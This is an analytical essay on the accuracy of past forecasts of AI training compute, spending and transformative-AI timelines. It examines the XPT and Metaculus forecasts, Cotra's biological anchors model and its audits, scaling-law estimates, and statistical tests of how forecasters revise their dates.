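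The outdated starting point explains most of the error for 2024. The superforecasters predicted $35 million, which was 3.5 times the $10 million that teams took as the current cost. The same multiple of GPT-4's $50 million cost would have given $175 million, almost exactly the actual $178 million. So they may have been about right about how fast spending would grow over two years but applied that growth to the wrong number. Similarly, an outdated starting figure could account for about half of the error in the AI Digest survey's revenue forecasts.

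Anchoring could produce a similar forecast. Hadshar found that forecasters with low answers had mostly multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while those with high answers had started from company budgets or the cost of projects such as the Apollo programme. In Løhre's experiments with software developers, an anchor moved estimates about 40% of the way towards it on a logarithmic scale. If an anchor of $10 million had moved the superforecasters' answer by the same proportion, their unanchored answer would have been about $81 million, with an error of −0.34 instead of −0.71. Anchoring of this strength would therefore account for about half of the error.

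The XPT data can't show whether forecasters anchored on current costs, because every participant had access to the same public figures. Even without anchoring, someone who reasons well from a current cost of $10 million will give a lower forecast than someone who starts from $50 million. An experiment could separate anchoring from sound reasoning by giving all forecasters the same history of costs, then asking a random half whether the next figure will be above $10 million and the other half whether it will be below $1 billion.

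Experts began the XPT with much higher forecasts than superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while superforecasters raised theirs a little. The experts' revision made their forecasts worse. They may have deferred to people with a better forecasting record, which is often sensible, or they may have found the arguments about flat costs and scarce data convincing. Organisers could test this by showing forecasters the same arguments with and without the names and records of the people who made them. The XPT evidence on this point is also thin, because only 14 to 19 experts answered the questions about spending and algorithmic progress, and no more than seven of them specialised in AI.

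Poor data only partly excuse these errors. A forecaster who knows that developers keep their costs secret should give a wide range, but the superforecasters' median 95th percentile for 2024 was only $70 million, and the outcome was at least two and a half times that. They were overconfident, and their central estimate was also too low. Current chip prices were public, but Hadshar found that some participants relied on outdated data about them and so predicted, without realising it, that future computing would cost more than it already did.

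The forecasts for later decades look even worse. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would grow by about 9% a year, doubling every 8.4 years, and reach only about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI's model, which extended past trends, assumed growth of 34% to 91% a year. Growth could not continue at those rates until 2050, since even 34% a year would multiply spending about 2,000-fold by then. But the superforecasters' medians imply that growth would slow almost immediately, which GPT-4's secrecy cannot explain. If the higher estimate for Grok 4 is right, developers passed the 2050 figure in 2025.

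### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) concerns the amount of computation, which avoids the problem of prices. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The question opened in January 2021 and covers several dates. For January 2022, the median forecast, made about a year earlier, was 16,980 petaFLOPS-days and the Metaculus result was about 13,500, a signed log error of +0.10.

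One version of the Metaculus page shows the same median next to a result of 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, but that result almost certainly belongs to a later date. The quartiles also match those for January 2022, and 321,000 is the first of several results listed for the group of dates. Scoring the median against it would make the forecast appear 19 times too low, with an error of −1.28, and turn a slight overestimate into one of the largest underestimates on record.

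Nearly two years ahead, forecasters gave a median of about 57,300 petaFLOPS-days for February 2023. The recorded result was 31,700, so the forecast was again too high, with an error of +0.26. That result covered only public models, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by then but did not announce it until March. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the price that Cotra had assumed in 2020 for 2025, GPT-4's $50 million would have bought about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days. Had the question counted that run, the forecast would have been much too low, with an error of around −0.6.

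Open Philanthropy commissioned a large set of AI forecasts on Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions with clear results. Forecasters had overestimated compute and the number of research papers but underestimated progress on benchmarks. The pooled errors showed no overall bias, so an average across AI forecasts can hide opposite biases.

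Prieto's result is weaker evidence about AI training runs than it sounds, because only two of the ten compute questions, the two above, concerned their size. The others were about the price of graphics chips and about supercomputers, which Prieto notes mostly run numerical simulations. The largest error was on chip prices, where forecasters expected about three times as much performance per dollar in January 2022 as buyers got. Prieto attributes this to the price rise after the pandemic, which had little to do with anyone's beliefs about AI.

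On cost, 17 forecasters gave a median of $127.7 million for the date that Metaculus has resolved, and the outcome was $178 million. The signed log error is −0.14, a fifth of the superforecasters' error in the XPT, and the outcome fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution ($60 million to $214 million). These forecasters had an easier task because they were predicting less far ahead and could start from public estimates of GPT-4's cost. Their better result fits the idea that missing information caused much of the error in the XPT, though better starting information would also have helped forecasters who were anchoring. The 17 forecasters' medians for two later dates were $379 million and $873 million, both above the XPT superforecasters' figure for 2050.

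### Extending a trend too far

In 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the largest training runs. AI Impacts quotes its main finding that compute had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, with an 18-month doubling time, would have given a 12-fold increase. OpenAI was describing past growth, but the trend was an obvious one to extrapolate.

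Training compute could not keep doubling every 3.5 months for long. At that rate, it grows nearly elevenfold a year. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, spending has to grow about eightfold a year to sustain the trend. A run costing $10 million would be followed within five and a half years by one costing more than $1 trillion. An XPT team calculated that staying on the trend until 2021 would have required a run costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3.

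Later analyses with more data found a doubling time of about six months. Over seven years, that rate gives 14 doublings and multiplies compute by about 16,000, while the faster 2018 trend gives 24 doublings and multiplies it by about 17 million. If compute really doubled every six months, someone who extended the 2018 trend for seven years would have overestimated compute by a factor of about 1,000, a signed log error of +3.

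The faster trend may partly reflect a jump in compute. In late 2015 companies began to train some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as earlier systems. A single line drawn through the data before and after such a jump is steeper than the trend on either side. Removing a jump of that size from the 300,000-fold growth leaves a doubling time of 4.3 to 5.5 months, which would close much of the gap with the later estimate. Exponential growth bias leads forecasters to underestimate growth because they misunderstand compounding, but here a forecaster who understands compounding overestimates growth by using too high a rate.

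The 2018 analysis also seems to have contributed to both of the spending errors. Cotra cited it to support a forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025. XPT teams saw that actual spending had fallen far below the trend and concluded that growth had flattened, when it had slowed but was still very fast. Epoch AI was more careful when it worked out how long the six-month doubling could last. It warned that its projections were unlikely to be good predictions, partly because Moore's law might break down.

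GPT-5 is a more recent case in which compute fell short of what a trend implied. Epoch AI estimates that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. GPT-4 had cost about ten times as much to train as GPT-3, and a forecaster extending that pattern would have expected GPT-5 to need far more compute than earlier models. Developers can also improve a model with better data or methods, or by dividing compute differently between the stages of training, so a model with a new name was not necessarily trained with more compute.

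GPT-5 did not set a new record for training compute, so questions about the "largest run so far" cannot show this surprise. A question about the compute of OpenAI's next flagship model would have revealed the error. Forecasters who use compute to predict abilities need both figures, because the best model on the market may not have had the largest training run.

### Outcomes that are also estimates

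Our World in Data rates its confidence in each estimate of training compute. The 90% range is a factor of about 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these are margins of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The Metaculus errors of +0.10 and +0.26 are therefore too small to show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, even if all the estimates behind the results were "confident".

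The XPT superforecasters' error of −0.71 is larger than the margin of error for a "confident" estimate but smaller than that for a "likely" one. Cost estimates add uncertainty about chip prices and about what to count. In 2023 Epoch AI put that year's largest run at $61 million, about a third of the figure Metaculus seems to have used for the same year. Measured against $61 million, the superforecasters' error is only −0.24 and the experts' is close to zero. The $192 million estimate for Gemini Ultra supports the higher figure, so the XPT forecasts were probably much too low, but the size of the error is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

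The newest models often have no public estimate of training compute. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected public records for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had an estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose the systems for an audit and did not try to list all releases, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole industry.

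Costa stresses that the gaps are not random, because whether a figure exists depends on the developer and the date. If the largest runs are among the missing ones, the recorded maximum will be too low, and forecasts will look higher relative to the outcome than they were. GPT-4's absence from the February 2023 result shows how large this distortion can be. If developers stop publishing compute figures, a future analyst could wrongly conclude that forecasters in 2026 overestimated compute.

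Total spending is better documented than single runs. A data insight among Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the $433 million spent in 2023. These figures include the cost of serving customers and running smaller experiments, so they don't show whether one XPT team was right to expect single experiments to stay small while total spending soared.

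Some forecasts never receive a score. Metaculus (2024) asked whether the US government would find that a model had used 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasters gave this a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025. Other questions depend on outside analysts' estimates. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and plans to resolve the question using Epoch AI's database and possibly estimates from other research organisations. A forecaster who correctly predicts such a run could still lose points if nobody outside the laboratory can estimate its compute.

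## Models of how much compute advanced AI would need

A forecast of how much compute developers will have can be used to predict the date of advanced AI only when combined with an estimate of how much they need. The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's median date for it was 2050, which many forecasters now think is much too late. Nobody has built TAI, so nobody knows how much compute it takes, and only the model's other inputs can be compared with data.

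### From brains and evolution to a date

According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra forecast transformative AI (TAI) by asking how much compute it would take to train TAI with 2020 machine-learning methods, and when somebody would be able to afford that much.

For the requirement she turned to biology. Hadshar lists the four comparisons, which Cotra called anchors:

- the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime
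- the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution
- the computing power of the human brain, as a guide to how large a model has to be
- the amount of information in the human genome, as a guide to how many parameters a model needs

All four depend on an estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. A common central estimate is 10¹⁵. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at that rate the lifetime anchor in its simplest form gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The evolution anchor is above 10⁴⁰ FLOP, nearly all of it from nematode worms.

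Cotra gave the brain-size anchor the most weight. It starts from the computation a model performs in a "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). Training compute is then

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon in subjective seconds × number of training examples.

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better. A second of text may be enough for predicting the next word, but running a company could take months. Cotra did not know which of these tasks TAI would resemble, so she used short, medium and long horizons. The table shows how the horizon affects training compute, using round numbers chosen for illustration (10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 10¹⁴ examples).

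| Horizon | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10³⁰ | 7.0 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10³³ | 10.6 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10³⁴ | 11.9 |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10³⁷ | 14.5 |

Each anchor gave a range of values, and Cotra combined the ranges using weights. The three versions of the brain-size anchor got 65% of the weight in total, and the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors got a combined 25%. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

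To get dates, she projected how much developers would spend on one training run and how much compute a dollar would buy. She also lowered the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms. The probability for a given year is the weighted share of the distribution that developers can afford by then:

P(affordable by year t) = Σ weight of anchor × P(requirement under that anchor in year t ≤ affordable compute in year t).

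The resulting probability was about 46% for 2050. Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives 10% for 2031 and almost 80% for 2100. These are probabilities that enough compute will be affordable, and somebody would still have to build the system.

The model's forecasts depend heavily on its inputs for spending, chip prices and algorithms, even if the compute requirement stays fixed. When Hadshar replaced those inputs with the XPT superforecasters' figures, Cotra's model gave only a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

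### How errors turn into years

Suppose the largest training run today has effective compute C, and this grows by a factor g each year. After t years it is C × gᵗ. Setting that equal to the requirement and taking logarithms gives

years = log₁₀(required / available effective compute) / log₁₀(yearly growth factor).

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows 10.7 times a year, it gains log₁₀(10.7) = 1.03 orders of magnitude annually and closes the gap in 11.7 years. If it grows 4.7 times a year, it gains 0.67 orders of magnitude annually and takes 17.9 years.

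Both growth rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), which reviews how Cotra's model has held up. According to Epoch AI's data, physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic progress adds a factor of 3.0, for a combined rate of about 10.7. The slower rate keeps the 3.6 but uses 1.3 for algorithmic progress, which is roughly what Cotra assumed. The two other rates in the table are estimates of the total growth that older models assumed.

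| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close 12 orders of magnitude | Years added by one more order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30.2 | 2.5 |
| 3.6 times | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 4.7 times | 17.9 | 1.5 |
| 10.7 times | 11.7 | 1.0 |

A tenfold error in the requirement therefore shifts the forecast by one year at the fastest rate and two and a half at the slowest. But the plausible requirements differ by far more than a factor of ten. Lengthening the horizon from a second to a year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude, which takes 7.3 years at the fastest rate (10.7 times a year) and 11.2 years at 4.7 times a year. Alexander writes that, on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude, the choice of horizon hardly matters compared with algorithmic progress. By this arithmetic it matters more, since raising the rate from 4.7 to 10.7 saves only 6.2 years over those 12 orders of magnitude. His claim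 that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out is better supported, and using only the most plausible anchor (a human brain with a horizon of hours to days) barely changes the model's dates.

The formula also assumes constant growth. Spending cannot multiply every year for decades, so the formula gives dates that are too early when the gap is large.

### The algorithmic progress input

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. An older study of six fields by Katja Grace suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

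In a passage that Alexander reproduces, Cotra says that she used these halving times as "anchoring points" and adjusted them upward, towards slower progress. She reasoned that researchers cannot measure progress towards a system that does not exist yet, so they cannot work on it as directly as on a narrow benchmark with a clear score. She added that such a system might need advances on several separate problems. She left "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust the halving times downward instead.

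A halving time converts into a yearly gain as follows:

yearly gain = 2^(12 / halving time in months).

Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months means that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 1.68 a year. Alexander gives Cotra's assumption as a factor of 1.3 a year, which corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months, so Cotra's adjustment roughly doubled Hernandez and Brown's figure. Epoch AI's factor of 3.0 a year corresponds to a halving time of less than eight months.

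If physical compute grows 3.6 times a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 1.68 times a year, as Hernandez and Brown's figure implies, growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes 15.3 years. Cotra's downward adjustment to the algorithmic figure adds 2.5 years. The other 3.7 years of the delay come from the difference between Hernandez and Brown's figure and Epoch AI's, so the model would have been far off even if Cotra had used the published number.

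Alexander blames the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on how hard the target is. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet with less compute, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra's argument about narrow benchmarks was reasonable, but an opposite effect seems to have outweighed it.

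The size of Cotra's error depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability actually fell. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to develop models of a given ability falls threefold each year. Some other estimates are about 6 times a year, and the highest run from 16 to 60. Over five years, Cotra's gain of 1.3 times a year compounds to 3.7-fold, while 2.5 gives about 100-fold, 3 gives 243-fold and 6 gives nearly 7,800-fold. The signed log error (base 10) in her five-year figure is therefore −1.4, −1.8 or −3.3 under these three estimates. All three are large underestimates, but the largest miss is about 80 times the smallest.

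The very high estimates of algorithmic progress are hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year and physical compute grew 3.6-fold, the gap of 12 orders of magnitude would have closed in about five years, in 2025. Either the requirement is well above 10³⁵ FLOP, or these estimates measure something narrower, such as how fast small models reach abilities that large ones already had. Multiplying compute by an efficiency factor is also a simplification, because a gain on one kind of task or size of model may not carry over to another.

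### Anchors and anchoring

Cotra uses "anchor" to mean a reference point that an analyst chooses because it seems relevant. An analyst can use one without anchoring in the psychological sense, but the experiments on software developers suggest that people have trouble noticing this bias in themselves.

Insufficient adjustment from an anchor does not explain the large error in Cotra's algorithmic progress input. As in a textbook case of anchoring, she started from a published number, a halving time of 16 months, and adjusted it by judgement. But she adjusted it away from the later estimate, and would have done better by staying at 16 months. Anchoring could at most explain why she did not seriously consider halving times under a year. Neither of her published sources gave one that short, so an unbiased forecaster might well have overlooked the possibility too.

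In a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph suggests a better candidate. Cotra estimated that machine-learning algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of algorithms in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

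If he is right, an estimate that should have depended on the state of the field was based on numbers unrelated to it, much as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Removing the 2.5 orders of magnitude would bring the date forward by 2.4 years if growth is 10.7 times a year, or by 3.7 years if it is 4.7 times. The effect could be up to twice as large, because larger models also need more training data. This does not prove anchoring, since the comparisons may be weak evidence that Cotra weighed correctly. One way to test for anchoring would be to give analysts different sets of inventions at random and compare their estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

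Anchoring may also affect a model's result. A modeller who watches the date change with each input can stop adjusting once the date looks reasonable, which may mean close to dates other people have published. There is no evidence that Cotra did this. She also had little choice of data on algorithmic progress, because she knew of only two systematic attempts to measure it.

### Crox's audit

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. John Crox compared it with Epoch AI's newer data in 2025. According to Alexander's summary of the results, Davidson and Cotra were both close on spending growth and chip prices, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Alexander says they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

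Crox's figures are further apart, with growth of about 2.5 times a year in Davidson's model and about 12 times in Epoch AI's data. They also show a larger error in the model's physical compute. The settings Crox lists for the model imply that spending on training compute grows about 1.9-fold a year, with slow improvement in hardware, whereas Epoch AI found that physical training compute was growing four- to fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, the gap in physical compute accounts for roughly half of the shortfall, so algorithmic progress was not the model's only large error.

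Cotra's spending forecasts up to 2025 were too high, which by itself makes her predicted date too early. This does not fit Alexander's description of her smaller errors as all leaning the same way as the large one.

Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers. In the audit, those numbers alone move full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also made a second change, which he calls more debatable, lowering the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He based the new figure on his judgment that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to full automation takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. This change alone moves the date to 2032. Both changes together give late 2028, and the average over his scenarios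 is 2030, partly because he expects compute growth to slow.

The revised compute requirement, which nobody can check yet, moved the date by about eight years, and the measured growth rates moved it by five or six. This weakens Alexander's conclusion that correcting one or two growth rates would have made the 2020 model look prescient. The conclusion may still be right, but the audit doesn't demonstrate it.

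If compute grows 2.5 times a year and TAI requires 10³⁵ FLOP, TAI arrives in 2050, close to Cotra's median. Raising the growth rate to 10.7 times a year moves the date to 2032. Keeping the original growth rate but lowering the requirement to 10²⁷ FLOP moves it to 2030. If TAI arrived around 2030, forecasters therefore could not tell from the date alone whether the growth rate or the requirement had been wrong.

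### Do biological comparisons carry any information?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, arguing that someone who does not understand how to build an intelligent system cannot learn from biology how much compute it will take. Similarly, an engineer in 1890 could have measured how much energy a bird uses, but could not have used this to predict when people would learn to build an aeroplane. If a number is unrelated to the answer, putting a wide range around it does not help, and neither does averaging it with others. Averaging cancels errors when the estimates are noisy measurements of the same quantity, but Cotra's anchors are competing theories of what determines the compute needed.

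Yudkowsky also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant before 2050. As Alexander reconstructs the argument, advanced AI would come early whether deep learning worked quickly or researchers had to find another approach.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He writes that most of the critique is aimed at assumptions about how AI will be developed that the report explicitly does not make, and that the compute estimates bound timelines more than they describe how AI will be built. Bounding timelines requires much weaker assumptions. If training with as much compute as evolution used would be enough, advanced AI would arrive no later than the year that much compute becomes affordable, because a better method could only bring the date forward.

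Using the brain as an upper bound answers part of the objection, because it assumes only that engineers will do no worse than a stated multiple of the brain, not that AI will work like one. But the bounds are far apart. An evolution figure of 10⁴⁰ FLOP is 16 orders of magnitude above the simple lifetime figure, which is equivalent to 24 years of growth at 4.7 times a year. Reading the model this way also changes what counts as a failure, because arrival in 2030 would be compatible with a latest date of 2050 but would count against a median of 2050. Cotra gave 2050 as her median, and readers mostly used it as one.

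The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model seemed complicated but depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the continuation of Moore's law, and remarked in passing that its algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model overconfident because it treated chip-price trends and algorithmic efficiency as fixed values. For example, if growth rates of 2.5 and 10.7 times a year are equally likely, a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP would be met in either 2050 or 2032, and a model that uses only the lower rate misses the earlier date. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts.

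In his 2026 review, Alexander mostly sides with Cotra on method and with her critics on the result. AI did improve through larger training runs, effective compute turned out to be a workable measure, and he sees no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. He considers reasoning models, which use more computation while answering, too small a departure from the trend to invalidate the calculation. That is disputable, because those models account for a large part of the progress since 2023.

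He also treats agreement with current opinion as a test of the corrected model, which gives 2030 and so "matches the current vibes". This compares the model with other forecasts rather than with an outcome. Many of today's forecasters also start from Epoch AI's data, so they would agree with a model that uses those data even if all of them were wrong.

### What the record can rule out

Developers can discover that an estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI is too low long before anyone can show that it is too high. If a developer trains a model with more effective compute than the estimate and the model is not transformative, the estimate was too low, at least for the developer's methods.

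Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 500 times the simple lifetime figure of 10²⁴. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year for five years, its effective compute would be about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. Requirements below that now look implausible, which removes the lowest part of Cotra's distribution. The limit is uncertain by at least a factor of 10 because both the training compute and the rate of progress are estimates.

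Alexander goes further, saying that METR's measurements rule out a horizon of seconds because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and has not transformed the economy. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon concerns how long it takes during training to tell whether a model has improved. A model could learn day-long tasks from much shorter training examples. Alexander's conclusion may be right, but METR's data do not directly establish it.

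Nothing so far separates 10³³ from 10³⁷. At 10.7 times a year those two requirements lie about four years apart.

### Requirements from scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as training compute grows. In 2023 Epoch AI proposed a "direct approach" that uses these laws to estimate how much compute advanced AI would need, without relying on biological comparisons. The approach is based on the idea that a model could replace an expert in work done through text if nobody could tell the model's writing from the expert's.

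The excess loss is the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss any model could reach. From each token of human text, an ideal judge gains a little evidence that a human and not the model wrote it, and on average this evidence equals the excess loss. So

tokens needed to tell them apart = evidence needed / excess loss.

To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100 = 4.6 nats of evidence. If a model's excess loss is 0.1 per token, the judge would have that much evidence after about 46 tokens. To go undetected for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper, a model would need an excess loss of no more than about 0.00046 per token.

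The exponents that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla experiments imply that excess loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.154. To pass for human over ten times as many tokens, a model therefore needs 10^(1/0.154), or about three million times, as much compute. That increase of 6.5 orders of magnitude takes 6.3 years if compute grows 10.7 times a year, and 9.7 years if it grows 4.7 times a year. Two analysts who disagree tenfold about how long a text has to be, or about how far real judges fall short of ideal ones, will disagree by that many years about the date. The approach replaces a guess about brains with measured curves, but its compute estimates are still very sensitive to the choice of target. The result is best read as an upper bound, as Karnofsky reads the biological anchors, since AI may do a job well without imitating how people write.

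Forecasters also have to connect loss to abilities, and this is the step they know least about. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports its models' loss on a fixed dataset kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models gained abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that the company calls transformative. OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels of loss. A forecaster in 2022 with a perfect scaling law could have predicted when loss would reach 0.8 without knowing what a model with that loss could do.

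In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, so OpenAI's progress over those nearly three years came almost entirely from further training after the initial run and from the shift to reasoning models. Anyone who forecast from loss alone would have expected far too little progress.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A further drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one. Some of the change could be an artefact. OpenAI says that the test set is small, and the figures may not account for a change in how its models split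 text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though thezvi doubts it. If the acceleration is real, a model that assumes one constant rate of progress, as Cotra's did for each anchor, will give dates that are too late even if it estimates the required compute accurately.

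## How forecasters revised their dates

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI until the technology arrives. But many forecasters publish a new date every few months, and the pattern of their revisions can reveal some kinds of bias before then.

A forecaster who makes good use of evidence should not expect to end up at a different probability. Suppose an analyst gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 but expects to give it 40% next year. Whatever makes the analyst expect 40% is already a reason to move. If p(t) is the probability at time t, the condition is

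expected value of p(t + 1), given everything known at time t = p(t).

This means that the expected change is zero, but the direction of the next change can still be predictable. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then years away, will be frighteningly capable. This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if GPT-6 is that capable and 10% if it is not, which makes 42% overall (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10). The estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, and these changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

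Most AI forecasters publish median dates, which need not obey the condition. If a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does, the median arrival is in year 7. There is a 90% chance that the first year passes without it, which moves the median to year 8, and a 10% chance that it arrives in year 1, six years before the median. The expected change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = +0.3 years, so even a perfectly rational forecaster's median can drift later on average. The drift looks larger still in the record of a milestone that has not yet arrived, because that record includes only years without an arrival.

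### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the condition into a test that requires no judgement about what the evidence was worth. They measure how much a forecaster's probability moves and how much uncertainty the forecaster loses:

movement = Σ (p(t + 1) − p(t))²

fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end.

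On average, a rational forecaster's probabilities move as much as their uncertainty falls. Someone whose probabilities swing widely without settling is therefore probably reacting to things that carry little information.

The invented forecaster below gives probabilities that AI will reach some milestone by the end of the year, and AI reaches it.

| Date | Probability | Squared change | p(1 − p) |
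|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | | 0.21 |
| April | 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| July | 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| October | 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| End of year | 100% | 0.16 | 0 |

The movement is 0.25 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.21, so this forecaster moved 19% more than a rational forecaster would on average. If AI had missed the milestone, the last squared change would have been 0.36 and the total movement 0.45, more than twice the fall in uncertainty.

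Neither figure shows that the forecaster did anything wrong. Someone who correctly gives a 25% chance of two heads in two coin tosses goes to 50% or 0% after the first toss. The movement is 5/16 if the first toss is heads and 1/16 if it is tails, so only the average equals the initial uncertainty of 3/16. For a forecaster who starts at 30%, Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound guarantees only that the chance of a movement of 0.45 or more is at most about 47%. A single path can fail the test only if it swings extremely. It can never fail for moving too little, because a rational forecaster may move towards certainty in tiny steps.

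The test becomes useful with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over three thousand people, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports-betting market roughly passed the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

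Forecasts that move too much suggest that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, while forecasts that move too little suggest that people cling to old views. The same person can do both. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are similar, they may overreact to each week's model release and underreact to a rare, decisive result.

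The test is poor at finding the kind of bias that matters most for AI dates, because a forecaster who consistently expects milestones too late can still react to each piece of news by about the right amount. That bias should instead show up as an average revision in one direction over many separate milestones. The test also needs probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected dates, however erratic, could be likely for a rational person, unless one also knows how uncertain that person was.

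### Metaculus on weakly general AI

The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has run for more than six years. The medians below come from stored copies of the question, except the July 2026 median, which comes from the site's list of AGI questions.

| Date of record | Median forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 1,523 |
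| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1,663 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1,674 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | about 1,700 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | about 1,800 |

In the just under 11 months between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved 16 months later. The passing of time could account for the whole shift, so it doesn't necessarily show that forecasters had become disappointed with AI. In August 2025 the quartiles were 9 January 2026 and 5 June 2030. Interpolating between them and the median gives about a 36% chance of arrival before 26 July 2026. Removing that 36% and taking the midpoint of what is left puts the new median in spring or summer 2029, later than the actual one. On this reading, other news made forecasters expect AI sooner.

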